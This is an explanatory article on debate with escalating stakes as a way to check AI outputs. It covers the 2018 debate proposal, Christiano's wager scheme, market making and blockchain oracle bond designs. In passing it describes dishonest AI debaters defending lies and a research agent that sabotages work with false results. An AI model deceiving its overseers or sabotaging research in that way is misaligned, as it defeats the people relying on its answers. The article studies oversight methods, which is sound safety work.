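# Debate with escalating stakes as a way to verify AI outputs

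## What a stake-escalating debate is

A stake-escalating debate is a procedure for settling a disagreement about an answer. Two parties defend opposite answers, and each must risk more than before to keep disputing. A judge, whose time is scarce, rules only if neither party gives way. Researchers have proposed such procedures for checking the output of AI systems. Similar procedures already settle disputes on blockchains, the shared public ledgers on which programs can hold and pay out users' money.

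The need for such a debate arises when a person has to rely on an AI answer that is too long or too technical to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had largely written. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, it withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers depend on experts, who can struggle too. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague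 tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

OpenAI had run into the same difficulty in February with only ten problems to look at, all from First Proof, a research-level mathematics challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company wrote that it had at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but came to believe it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outsiders.

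Mathematics is comparatively easy to check, since a formal proof at least settles whether each step follows. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the harder example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with several defensible choices. It also has unwritten requirements, such as not computing statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then reporting the most surprising one. No program can check all of that, and an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use the field's usual name, scalable oversight, for the general problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when the human judges have limited skill and time.

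### The 2018 debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed setting a second AI system against the first. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has reason to expose flaws in the other's statements. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The debates take place during training, and the two debaters can be copies of the same model. A user of the finished system would normally see only the answer.

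The proposal depends on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Their example of a long proof shows why it might hold. One debater says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check without understanding most of its words. The first debater can't evade the argument by rejecting one statement after another, because they committed at the start to where the first mistake is.

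Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^20 (about a million), and Bob doubts her. She must then state the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with the half he chose. After 20 halvings one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge therefore does some simple arithmetic and one primality test instead of about a million. Irving and colleagues show that a debate between perfect players could, in the same way, settle any problem in PSPACE (problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes) before a judge who can do only quick calculations. They call this an analogy because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Later protocols try to do without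 that assumption.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" was small. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest player had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of games. Without that commitment, the honest player won 74.4%. With four pixels the drop was steeper, from 85.2% to 59.7%. So much of the honest player's advantage came from making the dishonest player commit to one answer, which a bonded answer on a public record also does. Because the judge was a program, the experiment provides little evidence about human judges.

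### Adding stakes

A stake is anything of value that a party loses if its side of a dispute loses: money, the judge's time, or training reward. The 2018 game already has stakes in this sense, but they never rise, and every debate needs a verdict. To reduce the amount of human judging, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that people would have to judge only some of the debates. Escalating stakes are another way to reduce it. The parties show which disputes are worth the judge's attention by how much they will risk on them.

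Suppose Alice, who may be a person or an AI system, answers a technical question and posts a bond of 1 unit, which she forfeits if the procedure rejects her answer. Bob, a challenger, stakes 2 units on the claim that she is wrong. Alice can then stop or post 4 units to defend her answer. If she posts 4, Bob can stop or post 8. If one side stops, the other wins. The winner recovers all their own bonds and takes the loser's. Once Bob has posted 8, Alice may instead pay a fee of 3 units to call the final judge, which is the person, panel or vote that rules when neither side concedes.

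| How the dispute ends | Answer that stands | Alice's net result | Bob's net result | Judge receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disputes Alice's 1 | Alice's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice stops after Bob's 2 | Bob's | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Bob stops after Alice's 4 | Alice's | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Alice stops after Bob's 8 | Bob's | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Alice calls the judge and wins | Alice's | +7 | −10 | 3 |
| Alice calls the judge and loses | Bob's | −8 | +5 | 3 |

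A party that expects the judge to rule against it does best to stop early, since each raise adds to its eventual loss. If it holds out anyway, its opponent stands to win more. For example, Alice wins 2 units if Bob gives up at once and 7 if he holds out and the judge rules for her.

The example follows the rules of Reality.eth, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that answers questions for other programs (blockchain developers call this an oracle). Under Reality.eth's *White paper*, each new answer must carry a bond at least double the last and restarts a clock. When the clock runs out, the latest answer is final. Anyone can pay an arbitrator to rule before then. Anyone can also join the dispute, so a truthful party who has run out of money need not lose. In the white paper's worked example, four people post seven bonds, from 1 unit up to 64. One of them arrives only at the fifth bond, takes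 over the correct answer from the person who first gave it, and pays that person 4 units for it. The latecomer ends 36 units ahead and also receives the question's bounty of 100. The first answerer gains 6. The two people who backed the wrong answer lose 10 and 32.

### Three forms of escalation

Escalation is a sequence of moves in which each side must raise its stake or concede. Doubling is only one way to arrange it.

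The parties can instead bet on the judge's verdict at odds they choose. The judge hears the arguments only if their odds stay far enough apart for the bets to pay for the hearing. Paul Christiano described such a scheme in 2014, four years before the debate paper, in *Of arguments and wagers* (posted as paulfchristiano, 2020). Odds carry more information than a deposit alone because they show how confident each side is.

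The parties choose only whether to continue when bonds must grow by a fixed factor, as in Reality.eth. Ten doublings turn a bond of 1 into a bond of 1,024, so few disputes can run for long. *Augur* (2015), the white paper of a prediction market (a venue where people trade on future events), also has users post progressively larger bonds to dispute a reported outcome. If the bonds pass a threshold, Augur's token splits into one version for each possible outcome and holders must choose which version to keep, so the final judge is the whole body of token holders.

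In paid appeals, by contrast, a panel rules in every round, and each panel is larger than the last. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes Kleros, an online arbitration service that draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token. Jurors who vote against the eventual outcome lose part of their deposit, so the judges have stakes too. Kleros also requires both sides to pay for an appeal. If the next jury costs 10 units, the side that lost the last round must pay 30 and the side that won it must pay 20. The jurors receive 10, and the remaining 40 goes to whoever funded the side that wins. If only one side pays, that side wins without a vote. If neither pays, the last ruling stands.

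In Kleros, the number of jurors, and with it the fee, rises exponentially from one appeal to the next. The copy of the Kleros paper hosted by Nethermind says that most parties are therefore expected to appeal only a few times or not at all. Aragon, which ran a similar court, fixed the panel sizes in advance. According to the older documentation in Aragon's *Appeals*, the first appeal went to 9 jurors, the second to 27 and the third to 81. The appealing side had to put up three times the cost of the panel and the other side twice the cost, so a third appeal required the appellant to put up 243 times the fee for a single juror. Stakes in such a system reduce the work of the large panels but not that of the first panel.

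### What the stakes are for

A stake is meant to deter false claims, by making them lose money on average, and to spare the judge work, by ending most disputes before the judge has to look into them. Reality.eth is designed to do both. People who give wrong answers should lose money, and the parties should settle most questions cheaply among themselves, so the arbitrator can be slow and expensive in the rare case that reaches it.

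Both jobs depend on the verdict that the parties expect. In the example above, a party loses its bond only if it stops or the judge rules against it, and a party that stops does so partly because of the ruling it expects. Reality.eth's white paper acknowledges that the system does not solve the problem of getting true information, but passes it on to an arbitrator whom the user chooses. Escalation can therefore at best secure the honest answer, meaning the answer that a careful final judge would reach with enough time and information. That answer is usually true, but it may not be if, for example, the evidence no longer exists or the best experts share a mistake. Some questions have no clear answer, and the white paper warns that people may deliberately write confusing or self-contradictory ones.

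Arguments that honesty wins in such a game are usually about its equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering AI to answer almost all questions correctly. The definition needs to cover every equilibrium because if a game has one honest equilibrium and one in which lies succeed, training could end in either. Even a game with only honest equilibria helps only if training gets close to one of them, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees this.

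An equilibrium also depends on whether a party has an outside gain, which is what it earns, apart from the stakes, if a false answer is accepted. In the earlier example, Bob has posted 8 and Alice, who is lying, must concede or call the judge. With no outside gain, she does better by calling the judge only if she has more than a 20% chance of fooling the judge. If acceptance of the lie is worth 100 units to her, a chance of about 3% is enough. The 2018 game excludes outside gains because each debater cares only about winning the debate. Buhl and colleagues consider a research agent inside an AI company that sabotages the work by producing false results. Such an agent might value having those results accepted far more than any reward it gives up in a debate.

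Whether escalating stakes can verify anything then depends on whether a liar gives way as the stakes rise. A liar who has more money than the other party, or who stands to gain outside the debate, may keep defending the lie. The payoffs in the table favour an honest party only if that party can afford to stay in or someone else will step in to help.

If no one checks Alice's answer, as in the first row of the table, she gets her bond back whether it is true or false. Checking takes effort, and it seems least worthwhile when almost all answers are right. Irving and colleagues described how a similar problem could arise in training. Both debaters learn to be honest and lose the ability to point out lies, then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

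The final judge may still be wrong when a dispute gets that far. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. Buhl and colleagues list reliable human judgment among the assumptions their safety argument needs. An occasional random mistake by the judge would do limited harm, but a mistake the parties can predict is much worse, because it makes backing the false answer the better strategy from the first bond onwards. The honest side may then concede before the judge has seen the case.

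## Wagers that decide when the judge must listen

Paul Christiano devised his 2014 betting scheme for delegating decisions to very intelligent machines, which he calls an exotic application, where the overseer's time is scarce but the arguers have plenty. He illustrates it with two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces poverty at a reasonable cost. Each wants to win over Judy, the judge, who has far less time than either of them and may not understand the main considerations.

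In the simplest version, Judy asks both of them to bet $100 at even odds on who will win the argument. If one side declines, she treats the matter as settled and spends no time on it. If both accept, she hears them out, and the side she agrees with wins the bet. They are betting on what Judy will conclude, not on the minimum wage itself.

### The judge's profit

An even bet reveals only whether each side thinks it will probably win. Judy learns more if each side names the worst odds it would accept.

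Suppose Alice thinks she will convince Judy with probability *a*, and Bob thinks he will with probability *b*. Only one of them can win, so if they agreed about Judy, *a* and *b* would add up to 1. When both are confident, the sum is larger. Judy can then offer each of them a ticket that pays a pot *P* if she rules for its holder. Alice breaks even on average if she pays *aP* for hers, and Bob if he pays *bP*. Judy collects both payments and hands *P* to the winner, which leaves her with

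(*a* + *b* − 1)*P*

whichever way she rules. This is an arbitrage, a riskless profit from a gap between two prices. Because the profit doesn't depend on the verdict, it gives her no reason to favour either side.

Take a hearing that costs Judy 60 points of time, with both sides putting their chances at 2/3. She keeps a third of the pot, so the pot must reach 180. Each side puts up 120. The winner gets 180 back and is 60 ahead, the loser is down 120, and Judy has her 60. The pot has to grow quickly as the two sides come closer to agreement:

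| Alice's estimate of her chance | Bob's estimate of his chance | Pot needed for a 60-point hearing | Alice puts up | Bob puts up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| 60% | 60% | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| 52% | 52% | 1,500 | 780 | 780 |
| 1/3 | 90% | 257 | 86 | 231 |
| 10% | 90% | no pot is large enough | – | – |

Judy keeps raising the stakes until either the odds nearly meet, in which case she adopts them as her own estimate without hearing from anyone, or the gap between them is large enough to pay for her time, in which case she listens.

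The stakes have to rise because small bets reveal little about what people believe. Christiano points out that Alice would probably risk ten cents to win one cent, whatever she believed, if that helped her convince Judy. If convincing Judy is worth an extra *v* to Alice, she will pay up to *a*(*P* + *v*) for her ticket, where *a* is her chance of winning and *P* is the pot. Suppose she is lying, has a 10% chance of getting away with it and values success at 500 points. She will pay up to 68 points towards a pot of 180, as if her chance were 38%, but up to 550 towards a pot of 5,000, as if her chance were 11%.

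If Bob bids his true 90%, Judy's profit is *av*, or 50 points, whatever the size of the pot. A hearing costs her 60 points, so the stakes keep rising until the odds settle near 10 to 90. If the lie were worth 1,000 points to Alice, Judy's profit would be 100 points and she would hear the case. As long as Bob can keep matching the stakes, an outside gain can therefore get a liar a hearing but not a favorable verdict.

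In a hearing, the two parties together lose exactly what Judy earns. If both put their chances at 60%, the pair loses 60 points no matter who wins. Both would do better to settle the matter in any way that loses them fewer points. Christiano suggests they could do more research, consult an expert, give Judy a few points for her opinion on one key issue, or talk to her friends, and then revise their odds. Two parties who both gain from misleading Judy could also settle on a lie, so the scheme needs at least one party that wants the honest answer to win.

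### Betting on parts of an argument

Betting on the whole question saves Judy some time at best. Christiano expected more from bets on the claims made during the argument. Alice might summarise what a study shows, and Bob might answer that its analysis is so bad that Judy should ignore it. They then bet on which version Judy would find more helpful. If they agree on the odds, Judy uses those odds in the main argument. If they don't, she hears the smaller dispute and keeps the profit. Each side can support its version with further claims, which the other side can dispute in the same way.

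His example is a dispute about the number of trees in North America between two experts, one of whom wants to mislead Judy. They give separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If they disagree about the United States, they split it at the Mississippi, and they keep dividing until they disagree about a single hill, where the facts are easy to establish. The prime-counting debate in the 2018 paper narrows the dispute in the same way, but without bets. A liar who can foresee where the dispute will end shouldn't bet much on the first figure.

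In the debates Irving and colleagues describe, the players follow only one line of argument, and its outcome stands in for an exponentially larger tree of possible arguments. Christiano's parties can bet on many branches, and Judy gets a probability for each. That seems useful where a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. Betting odds also express confidence, and a debater who overstates a point stands to lose the bet.

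Christiano also worked on a version of the recursion without bets, which a team at OpenAI used in 2019 for debates between people about physics puzzles. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the rules. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument, and the other concedes or challenges each one. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

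The team was unsure what a judge should infer from a concession. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance. The honest debater should challenge that objection only if doing so is safer than conceding it and carrying on. A concession may therefore mean "you are right" or "this isn't worth the risk". Bets would help because a party can lose one claim without losing the whole debate, and because stopping at 45% concedes much less than stopping at 5%.

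Bets help less with ambiguous words. Christiano's rule is that Judy reads a claim as she would have read it at the start. If Bob claims that an algorithm is efficient, he can't win by explaining later that "efficient" has a technical meaning, unless Judy would already have understood it that way. The physics debates show how hard this rule is to apply. In a puzzle about a melting iceberg with air trapped inside, "the displacement of the iceberg" could include the air or leave it out. The dishonest debater could use whichever reading suited the step under attack, and the honest one often lacked the space to explain the switch. Barnes and colleagues responded by letting debaters question an earlier version of their opponent that had not seen the later argument, but the wagering scheme has no comparable mechanism.

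The tree example also assumes that both experts know every count. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which both debaters know the total but can only estimate the count for large parts of the range. The dishonest one adds a small error to the total and spreads it over the parts. The honest one knows the total is wrong but can't tell which half to challenge, and after enough random choices the disputed part is probably correct. In principle, bets could keep some of that doubt visible. If a claim rests on 1,000 independent parts, each with odds of 999 to 1 in its favour, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. But Judy would need very precise odds on every part and would have to multiply them.

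### Paying in the judge's time

For a long argument with many bets, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points. One point might be a minute of Judy's time, and the initial supply is the total time she is willing to spend. A party that runs out of points can't make any more claims or use any more of her time.

A few unlucky early losses could silence even a party that is right 60% of the time. Christiano's rule of thumb is that with *N* comparable claims, the stake on each should be no more than about 1/√*N* of the total pool. The square root appears because wins and losses partly cancel. If 100 independent bets are each close to a coin toss, the final balance typically differs from the expected one by about ten stakes. With a pool of 1,200 points, the rule limits each stake to about 120, and at that limit luck alone could typically shift a balance by as much as the whole pool.

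Under this limit, 100 bets of 120 points total 12,000 points, ten times the pool. Christiano treats the total staked as the time Judy would have needed to evaluate every claim, and the pool as the time she has to set aside. When claims rest on other claims, the ratio of total to pool grows exponentially with the number of levels. If each stake of 120 serves as the pool for 100 smaller claims at 12 points each, the total staked is 100 times the original pool. A third level, at 1.2 points per claim, makes it 1,000 times.

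It is a saving only if the parties settle nearly everything between themselves, because Judy's budget could cover only a small share of the claims. The stakes also shrink tenfold with each level. By the third level they can pay for at most about a minute of her time, so those disputes have to be as simple as the one about the single hill. In some subjects, arguments may not break down into disputes that simple.

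Christiano left other details open. To tell whether the profit covers a hearing, Judy has to know how long it will take. She could guess, or Alice and Bob could bet on that too. Christiano said he didn't know what would work best.

### Wealth and caution

In a comment on the 2020 post, cousin_it objected that the odds would not reflect the probability of anything, because they depend on which party is more tolerant of risk, meaning richer.

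Suppose two people each believe they have a 2/3 chance of winning, and each values money by its logarithm, a common model of caution in which losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. Someone with 2,000 points will pay up to 118 for a ticket to a pot of 180, as if the chance were 66%, but someone with 200 will pay only 99, as if it were 55%. If both have 200, no pot earns Judy more than about 22 points. To cover a 60-point hearing, they would need about 545 points each, compared with 120 each if neither minded risk.

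Even someone who doesn't mind risk can run out of money, and an honest party may run out first. In the fourth row of the table, Bob is 90% sure and has to put up 231 points against Alice's 86. If he has only 100, the largest pot he can support at those odds is 111. Judy's profit is then 26 points, so she doesn't listen.

Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the parties is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. He thought that if all the people who believe Judy would side with them are together willing to risk less than that, the dispute can't be resolved unless Judy risks some of her own attention. She can do this by giving people a budget of minutes to bet with, which should be enough as long as the budget is large compared with the disagreement.

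The first half of the reply understates what Alice must risk in the arbitrage as he describes it. Her stake is *aP*. If the pot just covers a hearing, her stake equals the cost of Judy's time multiplied by *a*/(*a* + *b* − 1). It is never less than that cost, and the two are equal only if Bob is certain he will win. Otherwise Alice has to risk more, and if both sides put their chances at 52%, she has to risk 13 times as much.

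The second half is stronger. An equal budget of points removes differences in wealth. A large budget also reduces the effect of caution, as the richer person's bid of 66% shows. This takes up Judy's time, and some parties may waste it. But she no longer depends on the honest side being rich, which is an improvement over a scheme that uses money.

Christiano's reply doesn't justify using the odds when there is no hearing. It addresses whether Judy can spare the time to listen, but cousin_it had asked what the odds mean. If Bob stops because he has run out of points, the odds at that moment partly reflect his budget, and Judy can't tell whether that is why he stopped.

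Another commenter, lionhearted, pointed out a problem that affects even rich parties. Someone who is 99% sure might still refuse to lay 80 to 1, because another person's willingness to take the bet is evidence of a mistake. When both sides are honest, adjusting for this evidence is sensible and brings their odds together. But a confident liar could exploit the adjustment by bidding high to make the honest party doubt itself. Parties that overrate their chances cause the opposite problem. They make *a* + *b* too large, so Judy hears cases that are not worth her time, though they do pay for that time.

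### Market making

In *Of arguments and wagers*, Christiano called his proposal simple enough to implement. There seems to be no published test of it, though a related idea has progressed further.

In *AI safety via market making* (June 2020), Evan Hubinger proposed training two models. The first, a predictor, estimates the probability that a human will answer yes to a question at the end of the procedure. The second, an adversary, produces an argument intended to move that estimate as far as possible. The predictor then revises its estimate and the adversary tries again, until the estimate stops moving. Developers would then deploy the predictor and discard the adversary.

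Hubinger explains the name with a trader who can influence the event that traders are betting on. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs 40 cents, and the trader knows an argument that would raise the probability to 70%. The trader can buy 100 shares for $40, publish the argument and hold shares worth $70 on average. A stable price suggests that no such argument remains. The price is then an estimate of what the human would think after hearing every argument, including those that nobody has made. Judy uses the odds in much the same way when Alice and Bob agree on what she would conclude.

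Hubinger's adversary, however, posts no bond and never has to choose between raising and conceding. It earns a training reward at each step for moving the estimate, and it must not optimize for reward from later steps. If it did, it could release its information gradually to collect more reward. Hubinger reports that Christiano rejected an earlier scheme of Katja Grace's, "How to buy a truth from a liar", because of this problem. Hubinger considers the requirement an advantage, because checking for any planning across steps seems easier to him than checking whether a debater plans beyond the current debate.

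Hubinger argues that his method should get closer than debate to what a person would believe on reflection, because it considers every potentially convincing argument and not only the two best positions. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a debate transcript of the same length can represent an exponentially larger tree of arguments, while the predictor can at best learn what a human would think after reading the arguments actually listed. The gap narrows if the adversary may cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions, but the human then has to trust answers that nobody has checked. Hubinger concedes that the process could also settle on a falsehood if people find the false arguments more convincing.

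Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version with openly available language models. Holmes showed that the models could play the two roles but left out the training steps, so the toy version could not test whether the incentives work.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the procedure on a larger scale, again by prompting models rather than training them. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued for a change. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. The team then compared the accuracy of the first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

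The results were uneven. Qwen 8B, a mid-sized open model, gained between 11 and 18 percentage points on all five sets. The two open models from OpenAI each lost accuracy on four of the five. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and lost a little on both ethics sets. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate. But their main comparison is with a model's first answer, so it doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of answering several times.

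No human judged anything in these runs, and the team assumed that both copies took part in good faith. A copy that argued badly lost nothing, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether a stake would make a dishonest copy back down.

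## Doubling bonds and the final judge

Unlike Christiano's scheme, a bond system doesn't require the parties to give odds, so a simple program can run the dispute until someone calls the final judge.

### How fast the bonds grow

Edgar (2017) described the design of Reality.eth, then called Reality Check. Its rules require each new bond to be at least double the last, so a party can also jump to a much larger one. Suppose a false answer carries a bond of 1. A challenger who posts 1,000 against it to look determined can still win only 1. If the liar instead jumps to 1,000 first, an honest challenger must post 2,000 but stands to win at least 1,000. Jumping can shut out an opponent who can't afford the next bond, but it doesn't worsen the rate of return for one who can.

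Almost anyone can be the final judge. Edgar planned to start with a company as arbitrator, and also foresaw panels of trusted keyholders, votes by a project's token holders, and Augur itself.

Augur has its own final judge and its own rule for bonds. The person who creates a market names someone to report the result. Under the February 2018 version of *Augur*, that reporter stakes at least 0.35 REP (Augur's token). Anyone who disagrees can contribute to a bond for another outcome, which must reach

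*B* = 2*A* − 3*S*

where *A* is the total already staked on all outcomes and *S* is the amount already staked on the outcome that the disputers favour. Once they fill the bond, their outcome holds *S* + *B*, which equals 2(*A* − *S*). That is twice the stake on all the other outcomes together. If nobody overturns it, its backers take the other stakes and earn 50%.

If the first report has a stake of 1 and two camps keep overturning each other, the bonds are 2, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on. Each bond from the third onwards is double the one before, so bond number *n* is 3 × 2^(*n*−2) times the first stake for *n* ≥ 2. Backing a third outcome costs more. After the first dispute, for example, a third outcome costs 6 and a return to the original one costs 3. A dispute therefore lasts longest when only two outcomes alternate.

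This limits the number of rounds. When a bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, which is 275,000 of the 11 million tokens, the dispute goes to a fork, which splits the token. If the first stake is 0.35 REP, the 19th bond is about 137,600 REP and the 20th is about 275,250. A market can therefore go through at most 20 dispute rounds before it settles or forks, unless a fork over another market interrupts it. Halving the first stake adds only one round.

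Twenty one-week rounds still take nearly five months, and the fork can take another 60 days, during which no other Augur market can settle. Version 2.0 of *Augur* lets small disputes go straight to the next round. Once a bond reaches 0.02% of all REP, the next round waits for a new weekly window, which gives honest users time to raise the money together. The designers consider it a critical failure if a false result stands because honest users ran out of time.

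### From a vote to the threat of a vote

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (Williams and Peterson, 2019) analyses the final vote first and then adds the bonds. Williams and Peterson had both helped write Augur's white paper, and the Forecast Foundation, the organisation behind Augur, funded their work.

The simple oracle is a vote with a delayed penalty. A pool of token holders earns a fee whenever someone asks a question. The holders report what happened, and the answer backed by the most tokens becomes the result. Before the next question, the oracle's users decide which holders reported truthfully and drop the other holders' tokens from the pool. Dropped tokens earn no more fees, so their price should fall.

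Many other oracles reward voters for agreeing with the majority, so a coalition that controls the majority can lie and collect the reward. In the simple oracle, a lying majority can win the vote, but its tokens can still lose their value.

The drawback is that every holder has to vote on every question, and a newcomer has to check every past question to learn which tokens still count. To reduce this work, Williams and Peterson add a dispute round. The person who asks the question also proposes an answer and stakes *d* tokens on it. If nobody objects, that answer stands without a vote. Any holder can object by staking 2*d* on another answer, which triggers the vote. UMA, the oracle behind the prediction market Polymarket, works similarly, with one challenge followed by a vote of token holders.

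Their Theorem 5 shows that the dispute round of this one-round oracle has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium if everyone expects honest play whenever a question reaches the vote. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every party's choice is best at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. In this equilibrium, the asker proposes the true answer and nobody disputes it. If the asker proposed a false answer, someone would dispute it.

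The proof works backwards from the vote, where the true answer wins. A holder who disputes a true answer loses 2*d*, while one who disputes a false answer gets the 2*d* back and wins the asker's *d*, a return of 50%. Holders therefore dispute false answers but not true ones. An asker who foresees this tells the truth, because lying would lose *d*. An outside gain from lying doesn't change this, because the false answer is always overturned.

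The one-round oracle is cheap to disrupt. Anyone can force a vote by proposing a false answer and losing *d* tokens. A rival platform might do this repeatedly to slow the oracle. A larger *d* would make the attack more expensive, but honest askers would have to put up more too.

### Many small bonds instead of one large one

Williams and Peterson reject a design that keeps the first stake small but requires anyone who objects to post a bond 10,000 times as large. A challenger who overturned a false answer would earn 0.01% on the bond. In their model, that return is enough to justify objecting because nobody has another use for the money. In practice, the challenger could earn nearly ten times as much in a week from a savings account that pays 5% a year.

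In their many-round oracle, the bond instead doubles each round, and only a bond above a set threshold triggers the vote. Suppose a liar opens with 1 and the two sides then alternate, posting 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The honest side stakes 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 and the liar stakes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. If the honest side wins, it gains 21, a return of 50%.

| Last bond | Liar has staked | Honest side has staked | Honest side wins | Return |
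|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 32 | 21 | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| A single bond of 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

The honest side adds money only after the liar does, so each new bond can win a prize in proportion to its size. The return is a little lower if the honest side gave the first answer. With bonds of 1, 2 and 4, it stakes 5 to win 2, a return of 40%, which rises towards 50% in longer disputes. Under Augur's formula, disputers earn exactly 50% in either case. Only the winner receives these returns, so raising makes sense only for someone confident enough of the verdict.

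With doubling alone, a rich attacker could force a vote without losing money by posting every bond on both sides, finishing on the true answer and recovering the whole 63. Williams and Peterson therefore destroy part of the losing stakes. Of the liar's 21, they destroy 4.2 and pay 16.8 to the honest side, a 40% return on its 42. An attacker who plays both sides now loses 4.2, which is more than the 1 it costs to force a vote in the one-round oracle but far less than the 21 that a liar loses against a real opponent.

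### Working back from the last bond

Theorem 6 extends the result to many rounds. It still assumes an honest vote and adds two conditions. Everyone must know that at least one token holder has not staked on a false answer, and the return for winning disputers must be between 0 and 50%.

Suppose a bond of 32 triggers the vote, and a false answer stands with a bond of 16. A holder with nothing staked on the false answer can post 32, expect to win the vote and gain 12.8. Everyone knows that such a holder exists, so even those who backed the false answer expect it to be overturned, and they too would gain by posting 32. A liar can foresee this and does better not to post the 16, so a true answer with a bond of 8 will stand. A liar considering a bond of 4 can likewise foresee that someone will post 8 on the true answer and that it will stand. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so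 the asker gives the true answer first.

The return has to stay below 50% so that anyone who disputes a true answer and then overturns their own dispute loses money. Suppose a true answer stands with a bond of 8. A schemer posts 16 on a lie, then posts 32 to overturn it. At a 40% return, the schemer loses the 16 and earns 12.8 on the 32, for a net loss of 3.2. At 50% the schemer would break even, and at any higher rate they would profit. The 2018 version of Augur paid 50% and destroyed nothing. Version 2.0 destroys 20% of the losing stakes and pays 40%.

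The argument also needs a last round to start from. Augur has one because its bonds reach the fork threshold after at most 20 rounds. Reality.eth has no such threshold, but anyone can end the exchange by paying the arbitrator. Without a threshold or an arbitrator, the richer side could keep posting bonds.

When all the conditions hold, nobody posts a second bond. If people do outbid each other, some of them must expect different verdicts or want something the model leaves out. The developer Micah Zoltu, for example, ran a crowdfunding campaign to force an Augur fork, which was meant to filter out inactive token holders, according to The Defiant. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question* reports that Augur did enter a fork in 2026, over a market about NASA's Artemis II mission.

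### What an honest vote costs

Williams and Peterson derive the honest vote from what they call the economic soundness condition:

*I* < ½(*p* − *p*′)|*T*|

Here *I* is the token holders' total gain from a false answer, including winnings from bets elsewhere. |*T*| is the number of tokens in the pool, *p* is the price of a token that stays in the pool, and *p*′ is the price of one that users have dropped. A false answer can win only if holders use at least half the tokens to lie or abstain, and each of those tokens then loses *p* − *p*′ in value. If a pool has 1 million tokens priced at $10 each and dropped tokens are worthless, a successful lie costs the holders at least $5 million, so the condition holds as long as *I* is less than that.

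The token has to earn that price through fees. Williams and Peterson take a betting site that charges a fraction *x* of every bet and asks *n* questions a year, each with the same amount *I* riding on it. If buyers of the token want a yearly yield of *Y*, the whole pool is worth *nxI*/*Y*. Half of that exceeds *I* only if

*x* > 2*Y*/*n*

The size of the bets cancels out, so the required fee depends on the yield and how often people ask questions. With weekly questions and a yield of 25%, a fee of 1% is enough. With monthly questions and a yield of 30%, the fee has to be above 5%. By the same formula, a site with one question a year and a yield of 25% would have to take half of every bet.

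Augur's designers work out a similar requirement for a fork. They compare the total value of REP with the money that users have riding on Augur's unsettled markets. The answer depends heavily on how many holders turn up to back the truth:

| Share of REP that backs the truth | Outside bets, relative to Augur's own | Price of a token on the false side, relative to one on the true side | Required value of REP, relative to Augur's own bets |
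|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | none | 0 | 2 times |
| just under 50% | half | 0 | 3 times |
| 20% | half | 0 | 7.5 times |
| 20% | equal | 5% | 10.5 times |
| 5% | double | 5% | 63 times |

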